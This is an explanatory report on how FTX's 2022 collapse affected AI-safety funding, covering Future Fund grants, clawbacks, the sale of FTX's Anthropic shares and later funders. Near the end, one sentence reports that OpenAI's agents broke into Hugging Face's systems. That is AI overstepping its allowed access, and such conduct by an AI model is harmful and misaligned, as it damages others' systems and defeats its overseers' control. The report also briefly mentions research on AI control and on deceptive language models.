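# What the FTX collapse and its Anthropic stake meant for AI-safety funding

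## How much AI-safety money came from FTX, and what was lost in November 2022?

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, a business where customers traded digital currencies and kept money on deposit. Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded it in 2019. It went bankrupt on 11 November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. In the months before, it had become one of the largest sources of money for AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of the money went to researchers as grants, but far more, $500 million, bought shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

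Bankman-Fried also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research, which used FTX customers' money to cover its losses. In early November 2022, the news outlet CoinDesk reported that Alameda's balance sheet relied heavily on FTT, a token issued by FTX. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX had already spent, invested or given away much of it. Bankman-Fried's wealth fell by nearly 94% within days (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). A jury convicted him of fraud the following year.

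The crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded AI safety because of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. One of its ideas is "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job and donating the proceeds. Bankman-Fried often told journalists that he had gone into finance only for this reason, as Kahn (2022) recounts in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*. Many people in the movement are also longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future and so worry about catastrophes that could cut it short, including those caused by engineered pandemics or advanced AI.

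### How the Future Fund gave money

The exchange's charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, began in February 2021 and opened the Future Fund on 28 February 2022 to make grants and investments aimed at improving humanity's long-term prospects. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund* that they planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle distribute up to $1 billion. Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money, and three of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, made major contributions. The fund set its target without disclosing its endowment, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of Reuters reporting (ABI, 2023), so outsiders could not check whether it had $1 billion.

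The FTX Future Fund started with a team of four. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna that was already the biggest donor to AI safety. When a reader asked what a second such fund would add, Beckstead replied that its work was "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's and its worldview very similar. The fund was supposed to differ in its method. The team used 2022 to test ways to give away a lot of money quickly, and reported on their progress in June (FTX Future Fund, 2022).

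The first was an open call, in which anyone could apply for any sum within a three-week window. The fund accepted 69 of more than 1,700 applications, about 4%, for roughly $26 million. The team was a little disappointed, because the work took about twice as long as it had hoped and most of the applications it liked came from people already in the field or in effective altruism.

The Future Fund was much keener on regranting, in which a funder gives chosen individuals budgets to recommend or make grants on its behalf. The fund argued in *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) that large funders often don't hear about the best opportunities. So it signed up more than 100 part-time grantmakers, gave each a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and set aside over $100 million in all. Regrantors recommended promising people or projects, and staff screened each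 recommendation for harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually approving it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. By mid-June they had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, although more than half of the regrantors had not made any.

Staff also picked projects themselves. They made only 25 grants and investments this way, but these were large (Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker, got $15 million) and added up to $73 million, more than half of the fund's total.

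AI safety depended on regranting far more than the rest of the portfolio did. By June the fund had committed about $20 million to AI in 76 grants. Regrantors made 60 of those grants, worth about $11 million, though they accounted for less than a quarter of the fund's money overall. Many of these grants were small. Thomas Kwa got $37,500 for three months of AI safety research; Andi Peng got $42,600 for four months of salary and computing. More than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, most of it in AI safety. Someone living on a grant that size may have no savings to cover a missed payment.

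The big sums went to a handful of organizations and professors. *ftx grants*, a copy of the fund's public lists from 27 July 2022, has these as the largest with a clear connection to AI safety or AI policy:

| Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5 million | Elicit, a research assistant that runs on a language model |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell University | $1.5 million | Theory of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) |
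| Federation of American Scientists | $1 million | High-skill immigration and AI policy, over three years |
| Anca Dragan, UC Berkeley | $800,000 | Algorithms that help AI systems learn underlying human values |
| Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley | $600,000 | Risks of deception and persuasion by language models |
| ML Safety Scholars Program | $490,000 | Nine-week summer course for up to 100 students |
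| Olle Häggström, Chalmers University of Technology | $380,000 | Research, outreach and policy work on AI risk |
| Gabriel Recchia, University of Cambridge | $380,000 | Models that help non-experts find flaws in other models' arguments |

The Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, is missing from the July copy. It got $1.25 million, according to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a newsletter article from December 2022.

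### Which total is right?

Published totals for the Future Fund differ mostly because they come from different dates. In mid-June 2022, the fund counted $132 million across 262 grants and investments and expected to make about $25 million in further grants soon. Together these come to about $157 million, close to the $160 million that, according to Kahn, the fund said it had awarded by 1 September.

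The June count for AI safety is $20 million. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* uses the fund's grants database to estimate about $32 million for February to August, excluding grants after 1 August because the bankruptcy put them in doubt. The New York Times used $30 million. A rise from $20 million to $32 million in six or seven weeks is steep, and some of it may come from a broader definition of AI safety, but roughly $30 million by late summer is a fair estimate.

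These figures all count what the fund promised, but grantees received less. In the clearest case, the fund pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a research website, but the website's founder, Max Roser, told Kahn that its trustees had turned the offer down after due diligence and that no money had arrived. A $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which sets up new charities, was on the fund's website on 31 August but had gone by 9 September, when a reader asked publicly what had happened to it. Some entries were also maximum amounts, such as the "up to" $490,000 the fund listed for the ML Safety Scholars Program. So $30 million is best treated as an upper limit on what AI-safety grantees received from the grants made by August, and it is hard to say how far below that the true figure is.

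### The $530 million

After the collapse, the New York Times reported a much larger figure, saying that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* repeated the figure while warning that funding for AI-safety teams was at risk. The figure is easy to misread as half a billion dollars in lost grants for the field.

About $500 million of the roughly $530 million total, or some 94%, went to buying Anthropic shares. This purchase made up most of a $580 million funding round led by Bankman-Fried and other FTX employees. The remaining $30 million or so is the Future Fund money already mentioned, which went to 70 organizations and averaged a little over $400,000 each.

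Buying shares differs from making a grant because the investor gets an asset it can sell, as FTX's bankruptcy estate later did, and the company spends the cash on whatever its business needs. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* roughly estimates that Anthropic had 10 to 40 safety researchers on a staff of 164, costing $6 million to $32 million a year. Even at the top of that range, $500 million would have paid for the safety team for more than 15 years, so most of it presumably went on other things. Someone who believes that having a safety-minded company among the leading AI developers itself contributes to safety could reasonably count more of the investment as safety funding, but the money still wasn't available to PhD students or small nonprofits looking for grants.

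Anthropic had already received all of its $500 million when FTX failed. The losses of November 2022 fell on the grantees, who had a claim to the other 6%, and on everyone who had been counting on grants in 2023.

### The resignation and the unpaid grants

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before the bankruptcy filing, and the fund stopped operating because it had no staff and no donor. In their resignation letter, all five of its members at the time, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". They also said they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" that paid for the fund.

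At least 20 researchers at top universities had been awarded more than $100,000 each, and university projects were due more than $13 million in total from the fund, according to ABI's summary of the Reuters report. Some of these researchers never received the promised money. Others had been paid and were trying to return it before a court could order them to. The $13 million covers every subject the fund supported, but a good share was for AI safety, since the university grants for AI safety in the July lists add up to about $4 million.

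The journalism nonprofit ProPublica is a better documented case, though its grant had nothing to do with AI and came from a different Bankman-Fried charity. His family foundation, Building a Stronger Future, had promised it $5 million for reporting on pandemics and bioterrorism. The first instalment arrived in February 2022, and the next two were due in April 2023 and April 2024. In November 2022, ProPublica's leaders told staff that both remaining payments were on hold and that the work would continue using other resources. Unlike a newsroom of that size, a researcher four months into a first grant usually can't carry on without the money. This is why it mattered that Open Philanthropy opened an emergency application process for stranded grantees, according to the Longterm Wiki.

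AI-safety groups said less in public. People connected with them told the New York Times anonymously that they worried about having to return money they already had.

### FTX's share of AI-safety philanthropy

FTX's share of AI-safety funding depends on which funding is counted. The most useful total is probably the AI-safety grants that the four main funders in and around effective altruism made in 2022, which *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates. Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave about $7 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which specializes in small grants to individuals, gave about $5 million. The Future Fund's $32 million brings the total to $117 million, making FTX's share 27%.

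Using the fund's own June figure of $20 million instead lowers the share to 19%. Keeping the original FTX figure but adding AI companies' spending on their own safety teams (very roughly $32 million a year) and about $3 million from academia and small donors to the total gives 21%. The share depends heavily on whether the Anthropic shares count as AI-safety funding. If they do, FTX supplied 86% of the four funders' total. For grants alone, between a fifth and a quarter seems about right, though an unknown part of that money was never paid. That made FTX the second-largest donor, well behind Open Philanthropy but several times larger than the third.

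FTX's share of one year's grants understates what people thought they had lost. The Future Fund committed its $32 million in about five months. At that pace, it would have committed around $77 million in a full year, slightly more than Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety, although the one-off open call probably inflated the pace. The fund had also talked about giving much more. About 15% of its money had gone to AI by June, and the same share of $1 billion in a year would be $150 million, twice Open Philanthropy's AI-safety spending. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts the fall in expected longtermist funding, including for causes other than AI, at potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

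Nobody had a legal claim to that money, and much of it probably never existed, given the state of FTX's accounts. But the fund had encouraged people to plan around it. In its launch announcement, the fund asked for projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and on its application form it asked how much a project could use annually "at maximum scale".

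## Did grantees have to repay, and what became of the Anthropic shares?

Grantees who had already received FTX money soon worried that they would have to return it. The administrators of FTX's bankruptcy estate (the company's remaining assets and legal claims) had a duty to recover what they could for customers and other creditors, and they started with the largest donations. Several big recipients repaid, while most small ones probably paid nothing. The administrators also sold the Anthropic shares for about $1.34 billion, which went to creditors too.

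### How a clawback works

In a clawback, a bankruptcy estate uses the law to recover money that the failed company paid out before it collapsed. Without clawbacks, anyone paid just before a collapse would keep everything, and the other creditors would share whatever was left. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel explained the two main types to worried grantees a few days after the bankruptcy, in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022).

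A preference claim covers the 90 days before the bankruptcy. Nearly all the FTX companies filed on 11 November 2022, according to the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order*, so the window opened in mid-August. The estate has to show that the company was insolvent and was paying an existing debt, and that the recipient got more than it would have by waiting to be paid with the other creditors. It doesn't have to show intent to harm.

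The counsel thought the estate would probably ask grantees for this money, but one commenter had understood from other lawyers that preference claims were "very unlikely" to apply to Future Fund grantees. Both could be right, because, as another commenter pointed out, a demand letter costs almost nothing to send, so the estate might ask even if its claim was weak. Preference claims concern payments of debts, and a gift isn't one, although an instalment due under a binding grant agreement might be.

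A fraudulent transfer claim reaches back two years under federal law, in this case to November 2020. The estate can also use state laws, which often reach back four. Despite the name, the recipient needn't have done anything wrong. The estate can win by proving that the company meant to cheat its creditors or keep the money out of their reach. It can also win without proving intent if the company was insolvent and got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return.

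Recipients have a defence if they took the money in good faith and gave the company value for it. Most grantees had no idea about the fraud, so good faith was much easier to show than value. A firm that charged FTX a fair price for cleaning its offices left creditors no worse off overall, because FTX got what it paid for. A researcher who spent a grant on alignment research may have done exactly what the grant was for, but FTX got nothing it could sell to repay customers. Some commenters wondered whether donations had improved FTX's reputation and whether a court might count that as value, though even the person who raised the idea called it cynical.

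The people a charity had paid were at less risk of having to return money than the charity itself. Jason, a public-sector attorney who answered many grantees' questions online, said employees and suppliers should be fine because they had sold their labour or goods at a fair price.

Since 1998, US law has also protected some charitable donations from clawbacks. But the protection covers only donations by individuals, up to a share of their income, and doesn't apply if the donor intended to defraud creditors. So it was little help to grantees whose money came from companies at the centre of a fraud.

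What did help was the deadline. The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, which gave it until November 2024.

### A worked example

A hypothetical researcher signed a grant agreement for $60,000 in June 2022. FTX paid her $40,000 on 1 July and $20,000 on 1 September. By 11 November she had spent $45,000 on living costs and computing and had $15,000 left.

Only the September payment falls within the 90 days, so a preference claim could recover at most $20,000. Both payments fall within two years, so a fraudulent transfer claim could recover all $60,000. Having spent the $45,000 as agreed would help her very little, since her research gave FTX nothing of financial value. If she lost, she would have to repay that $45,000 from other money.

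Suppose the estate's lawyers sent her a letter in January 2024 demanding the full $60,000. She could pay, offer a smaller sum, or wait. Neither the letter nor negotiations would extend the estate's deadline to sue, which was 11 November 2024. If she signed nothing and the estate didn't sue by then, she would keep the money. Waiting would be risky but probably reasonable, because a lawsuit could easily cost the estate tens of thousands of dollars, and she might be unable to pay if she lost.

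### Who repaid

Grantees couldn't wait two years to find out where they stood. Open Philanthropy's counsel acknowledged that some needed to know in November 2022 whether they could pay their rent. Grantees also disagreed about what they owed morally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest AI-safety researchers, argued in *IMPCO don't injure yourself by returning FTXFF money* (2022) that people who had already done the work had no legal or moral duty to return their pay. He thought those who could no longer do the work might return some of the money once it was clear that it would reach customers, but should keep enough for a month of job hunting. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* argued instead for helping the estate, and noted that Yudkowsky was mainly discussing money that grantees had already spent.

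The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still had most of its $1.25 million grant when FTX failed, and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. ARC concluded in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally) belongs to FTX customers or creditors" and set it aside. It called this a particularly easy decision for itself, but a more complex one for organizations that had already spent their grants. In 2024 it returned the grant to the FTX estate, less legal and administrative expenses.

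Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed many effective altruism projects, including the careers service 80,000 Hours, repaid far more. The charities announced in *EV updates* in December 2023 that they had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. They funded the settlement only with money that had come from FTX or whose original donor had agreed to this use.

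Official documents support the total. The UK charity regulator reported that the British charity had returned about $4.2 million, in a passage quoted in *habryka's quick takes*, and the American charity's court motion put its payment for 2022 at about $22.5 million. Effective Ventures then began turning its projects into independent organizations, partly because the FTX episode had shown the drawbacks of keeping so many within one legal structure.

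Recipients outside AI safety made similar choices. According to Fortune (2023), Stanford University decided to return the money it had received, about $5.5 million, mostly for pandemic research. ProPublica (2022) promised to return the $1.6 million it had already received and reached an agreement with the estate a year later.

The estate had more trouble with the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco. In October 2023 it asked the bankruptcy court for permission to demand records about $6.5 million that the center had received between May and September 2022, more than any AI-safety recipient got in the Future Fund's July lists. The estate was investigating the center, not suing it, and it is unclear what came of the request.

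The estate did sue one AI-safety organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, California. The suit, filed on 13 May 2024, also named the Center for Applied Rationality (Lightcone's legal parent) and the company that owned the venue. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists it as a fraudulent transfer case. According to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, the complaint covered a $2 million grant from March 2022 and 14 later transfers worth $2.9 million. It also sought a $1 million deposit toward buying the venue, which the estate described as an unpaid loan, and accused the Center for Applied Rationality of ignoring the estate's messages for months.

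Lightcone says it had spent or committed nearly all the grant money before FTX collapsed. It ignored some of the messages on the advice of every lawyer it interviewed, but later thought that advice was a mistake. Open Philanthropy declined its request for money to repay creditors. Lightcone then offered the estate roughly $700,000, a large part of its cash and other assets, and the estate refused without making a counteroffer. It is unclear how the case ended.

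ARC and Lightcone may have had similar views about the victims of the fraud, but ARC could act on its views because it still had the money.

### What happened to small grantees

In May 2024, a court-appointed examiner published a review of the investigations into FTX. *FTX Examiner Report*, by Open Philanthropy's legal team, quotes its findings on charities. The estate's lawyers worked down a list of more than 1,200 donations, starting with the largest. They had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing any of them, an average of at most $1.4 million each. Effective Ventures probably accounts for almost 40% of the total. For the smallest donations, the lawyers decided that further action would probably cost more than it recovered.

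It wasn't clear what the cutoff was for demanding repayment. Many people with grants under $50,000 had received demand letters, and the legal team suggested that their attorneys might point to the examiner's finding. Some institutions with fairly small grants didn't wait for a letter. The Logic reported in *Ottawa's Heart Institute promises to return US$250,000 grant from bankrupt FTX empire* that the University of Ottawa Heart Institute had promised to return its grant. Western University in Ontario, however, said it would wait for a direct request before returning US$150,000.

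For most of the others, the threat ended in November 2024. The estate could have tried to extend its deadline for suing but apparently didn't, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, by the same Open Philanthropy lawyer. Grantees were then safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed a tolling agreement, a contract that pauses the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand said foreign laws might allow more time (six years in his case), but doubted that the estate would hire lawyers there over a small grant. Another commenter had donated the whole grant to global poverty charities, since the estate no longer seemed likely to want it.

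The worst fear of 2022, that a court would order hundreds of individual researchers to repay their salaries, doesn't seem to have come true. But the uncertainty meant that for two years grantees had to keep money in reserve or risk owing more than they had, and many had to pay for legal advice.

### How the estate sold the Anthropic shares

Anthropic kept its $500 million because it had given shares in return. Alameda had agreed to the investment in October 2021. The money bought about 44.54 million preferred shares, or 13.6% of the company, according to Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article by the crypto news site Decrypt. That is about $11 a share. FTX still had the same number of shares in early 2024, but they made up only 7.84% of the company because Anthropic had issued new shares to other investors.

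Judge John Dorsey approved a sale in February 2024. In March, the estate agreed to sell 29.5 million shares, about two-thirds of its holding, to 24 buyers for $884 million, or $30 a share. Court documents cited in The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* and a similar report by Unchained (2024) list the main buyers. The last column below shows what their shares would have been worth on 19 November 2026, Anthropic's first day on the stock market, if they had kept them all.

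| Buyer | Shares bought | Price paid | Value at first-day close |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIC Third International Investment, Abu Dhabi | 16.6 million | $500 million | $16.1 billion |
| Jane Street, a trading firm | 3.3 million | $100 million | $3.2 billion |
| Funds managed by Fidelity | 1.5 million | $44–50 million | $1.5 billion |
| Craig Falls, Jane Street's head of quantitative research | about 0.7 million | $20 million | $0.6 billion |

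The venture capital firm HOF Capital and the Ford Foundation, a large charity, also bought shares. The estate sold the remaining 15 million or so shares later in 2024 for roughly $456 million, again about $30 each. This brought the total to $1.34 billion, 2.7 times what FTX had paid.

Jane Street has attracted the most attention because Bankman-Fried used to work there. In *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, Grigera Naón (2026) credits the firm with the whole $1.34 billion purchase. This can't be right, because Jane Street spent about $100 million in March, and its total would have been under $560 million even if it had bought every share in the later sale.

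Abu Dhabi's purchase was five times as large as Jane Street's in March. The buyer, ATIC, has links to Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds. The estate had refused to sell to Saudi investors, according to a CNBC report cited by The Block, but it did sell to Abu Dhabi, which is also a Gulf monarchy. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for warning about authoritarian governments' use of AI while Abu Dhabi owns part of the company.

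### What would the shares be worth now?

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading. At that price, Basis Desk values FTX's old holding at $43.28 billion, about 32 times what the estate received for it.

The larger figure assumes that each old share had become ten new ones, since 44.54 million shares at $97.17 each come to only $4.3 billion. Companies often split their shares before listing to lower the price of each one, and other figures suggest that Anthropic did too. In early 2024, 44.54 million shares were 7.84% of the company, so it had about 570 million shares in total. Shortly before the listing, a price of $78 a share valued it at roughly $1.4 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. Anthropic could hardly have sold enough new shares to increase the number more than thirtyfold in under three years. With a ten-for-one split, the rest of the increase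 is roughly threefold, which is plausible for a company that raised so much money.

That gives FTX about 445 million of the new shares, or 2.5% of the company. The company was worth about $1.74 trillion at the first-day close, which makes FTX's share worth about $43 billion.

Some published estimates are much higher. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) multiplied 7.84% by a hypothetical valuation of $1.5 trillion. The article mentions that this leaves out later dilution, but dilution makes an enormous difference. To keep a 7.84% stake, FTX would have had to spend many billions of dollars buying more shares in every funding round.

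### Did AI safety lose $43 billion?

Bankman-Fried still thinks the sale was a mistake, and he criticized the administrators for it in a November 2026 interview with the New York Times, Grigera Naón reports. Before his sentencing in 2024, his lawyers went further, arguing that the money had "always been available" and that FTX had never had any losses. But customers who tried to withdraw their deposits in November 2022 couldn't get them, and a later profit doesn't change the fact that their money was taken. Prosecutors made much the same point when they asked the judge to exclude the value of the Anthropic shares from the trial. They argued that the investment had come from customers' funds, so its later success was irrelevant.

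The complaint about the price is more reasonable. If the administrators had kept the shares until the listing, they could have covered everything FTX owed several times over. They also sold other assets that later rose sharply in value. In 2023 they sold a stake in Anysphere, which makes AI coding software, for the $200,000 FTX had paid. A later takeover reportedly valued the whole company at $60 billion.

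But nobody knew this in early 2024. The estate then had about $6.4 billion in cash and owed customers and other private creditors about $11 billion, so it needed money. Fortune (2025) explains that customers' claims were also fixed in dollars at the prices of 11 November 2022. Customers would therefore have borne the loss if Anthropic had failed, while much of the gain from a very large success would have gone to someone else. Although it looks like a terrible trade now, taking $1.34 billion in cash made sense on those terms.

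AI-safety groups never had a claim to the $43 billion, whoever was right about the timing of the sale. If the administrators had waited, the proceeds would have gone first to the people FTX owed. If Bankman-Fried had left customers' deposits alone, he might not have had $500 million to invest in Anthropic. He could have given some of the gains to AI safety only if FTX had survived, which would have required him to replace billions of dollars in missing deposits before anyone noticed.

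A few people in AI safety may have had a small claim on the proceeds. Grantees with a binding agreement for money FTX hadn't yet paid could claim it from the estate as unsecured creditors, although Open Philanthropy's counsel warned in 2022 that there might be nothing left for them.

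## Who paid for AI safety after FTX?

Grantees who never received their FTX money couldn't wait for the bankruptcy proceedings to finish. They looked mainly to Open Philanthropy, which became an even more dominant funder after its main rival collapsed. By late 2026 there was a prospect of far more money. Much of it was in Anthropic shares that the company, its staff and its founders had promised to give away, though hardly any of those promises mention AI safety.

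### The emergency response

In November 2022, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, announced a pause on most new longtermist commitments, including those for AI safety. With FTX gone, the same projects had to compete for much less money, so a grant that had looked worthwhile that summer might no longer look worthwhile. Open Philanthropy's own resources had shrunk too, because much of Moskovitz's fortune was in Meta shares, which lost almost two-thirds of their value that year. The pause ended in January 2023, but Open Philanthropy kept a higher bar for new grants.

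Open Philanthropy separately invited grantees who had lost Future Fund money to apply for help. It recommended $753,162 for the career transitions of affected individuals, which would cover about 19 people at $40,000 each, roughly the size of many of the fund's small grants. The total excludes rescue grants to organizations, so Open Philanthropy's full response was larger, but it was never meant to replace what FTX had promised.

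Smaller funders filled some of the remaining gap in 2023. Lightcone Infrastructure started Lightspeed Grants with about $5 million, mainly from Jaan Tallinn. Manifund, a website where donors and projects find each other, revived the Future Fund's idea of regranting with around $2 million. The Long-Term Future Fund appealed to the public for donations, and Open Philanthropy, the largest AI-safety donor, offered to add two dollars for every dollar given, up to $3.5 million.

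These sums are small next to the Future Fund's roughly $32 million for AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mattered more over time. It and Lightspeed Grants have together distributed more than $100 million using Lightcone's software, according to Lightcone Commons, Lightcone's newer funding platform.

### How much the field relied on Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy gave $73 million to AI safety in 2022, 62% of the $117 million from the four main funders. Without FTX's money, and with all other funding unchanged, Open Philanthropy's share would have been 86%. Adding companies' own safety teams, academia and small donors to the total lowers the shares to 48% with FTX and 61% without it.

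Open Philanthropy's true share of AI safety funding after 2022 was probably somewhat lower than 86%, since other donors gave more and new ones arrived. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in December 2024 that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, supplied more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. Good Ventures pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, so his estimate measures nearly the same share, though he counted a wider set of donors. It seems safe to say that Open Philanthropy supplied more than half of the funding in the two years after the collapse.

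Open Philanthropy kept making large grants. In February 2025 it offered $40 million for technical AI-safety research in a single call for proposals. That November it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, partly because it wanted to work with more donors. It has since given $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their users. The grant is half as large as Open Philanthropy's total AI-safety spending in 2022, though it may cover several years. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

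Coefficient now expects to have much more to spend, but the largest new commitments it has announced are for global health. Reid (2026) says in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient and Good Ventures will give $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028 to programs recommended by GiveWell, which looks for charities that save lives cheaply. About $2 billion of this is for malaria. The reasoning is that cheap ways to save lives will become scarcer as more donors arrive, so it is better to give sooner. The same argument could apply to AI safety, perhaps more strongly for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon.

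### Good Ventures and its Anthropic shares

Part of Coefficient's new money may come from Anthropic, in which Moskovitz was an early investor. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites a spokesperson who told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. The couple didn't disclose which nonprofit.

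Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, says in a social media post that Good Ventures owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million in early 2025, and that it makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. Neither the owner nor the figure is confirmed. The growth is plausible because investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed, a roughly 24-fold increase, though new shares issued in between would have reduced the gain for existing owners.

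If Bass is right, this investment is worth almost as much as everything Coefficient has directed to all causes since 2014, which Pollard puts at more than $8 billion. But owning AI shares doesn't commit a foundation to funding AI safety. Coefficient has already promised some future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to pay for mosquito nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

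### Other funders in 2025 and 2026

Tallinn remained the most important individual donor after Moskovitz and Tuna. He also led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) guesses that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied up in AI. Chen co-founded Manifund and so knows many of the donors.

Governments had also become funders by then. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched a £15 million program of alignment research grants in 2025, with several companies and foundations as partners.

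AI companies fund most of their safety work by employing researchers, but some also support outsiders. In late 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Thinking Machines Lab, which makes the Inkling models, announced a smaller program in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), offering up to $50,000 per project in credits for its own model-training service. Credits are useful for experiments but don't cover living expenses, so they wouldn't have helped most of the people who lost FTX funding.

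Some of the newer funds specialize. The Astralis Foundation, working with Macroscopic Ventures, set aside about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. It planned to make most grants between $100,000 and $2 million, according to the foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. The much smaller Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. Its manager reports in Harms (2026), *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, that it awarded $75,000 in two rounds of prizes for finished research and hoped to add more than $60,000 in December.

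Grantees had more places to apply than in 2022. But each funder has its own form, deadline and tastes, and donors may all wait for someone else to fund a project that several of them like.

### How Lightcone Commons splits the bill

Lightcone Commons tries to solve both problems. Applicants write one proposal, which many donors and paid evaluators can read. The donors then share the cost of the projects they agree on.

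Lightcone argues that donors gain by going last, unlike investors in companies, who get more shares for their money by going early. If somebody else has already paid for a good project, the last donor can spend their money on something only they care about. But if everyone waits, good projects go unfunded and the donors who do give first feel exploited.

The platform divides a project's cost among the donors who want to support it, in proportion to how much each is giving in that round, regardless of who decided first. Suppose one donor is giving $3 million in total and another $1 million, and both want to support a project that needs $200,000. The first pays $150,000 and the second $50,000. If a third donor who is giving $4 million also likes the project, the three pay $75,000, $25,000 and $100,000.

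Donors also pay a 5% fee, or $10,000 on this grant. Lightcone keeps three-fifths of it and the evaluators get the rest. Donors can follow an evaluator they trust or choose for themselves. Before they commit anything, they can see almost all the evaluations and simulate where their money would go.

Lightcone admits that the algorithm isn't perfect. For example, a donor could see in the simulation that others will probably cover a project and withdraw support for it. The rule removes the reward for being slow but can't make donors reveal what they really want to fund.

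Applying is meant to be easy, and the form has only four required sections. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* says that individuals and businesses can apply as well as charities. Evaluators can also recommend groups that haven't applied, and they see applications sent to Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. A donor with a narrower interest can sponsor a themed fund. One example, described in Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, is sponsored by Ought, a former Future Fund grantee. Applications to that fund also enter the general round, so other funders may support a proposal that doesn't suit the sponsor. Harms plans to use the platform for very small corrigibility grants.

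Lightcone Commons has completed its first round. Like the Future Fund's regranting, it relies on well-connected individuals. The Future Fund's regrantors all drew on one fortune, while evaluators on the new platform advise several donors, so a project can survive the loss of one. Donors promise nothing in advance and can leave at any time. This avoids a repeat of the broken promises of 2022, but a researcher who needs two years of salary doesn't know who will pay for the second.

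### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion. The listing made the company's staff rich and gave a market price to several very large promises to charity. The main terms of these promises come from the company's S-1, the document a business files with the US securities regulator before listing. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the terms and calculates what the promises were worth on 23 November, when the shares closed at $87.64. The table uses that price throughout.

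| Source of money | Value | How binding is it? | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has contributed the shares, but to a company it owns | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees | about $21 billion | Employees pledge through a formal company program | Spring 2027 for most shares |
| Anthropic's match | about $49 billion | The company has filed the terms and reserved shares | When employees give |
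| Co-founders' pledge | about $118 billion | Not legally binding | Some shares around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The Public Benefit Fund has 846.8 million shares, or 5% of Anthropic. Anthropic's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. TechCrunch reports that the starting point is the $83 listing price, so the first addition could come at $124.50 a share, 42% above the price on 23 November.

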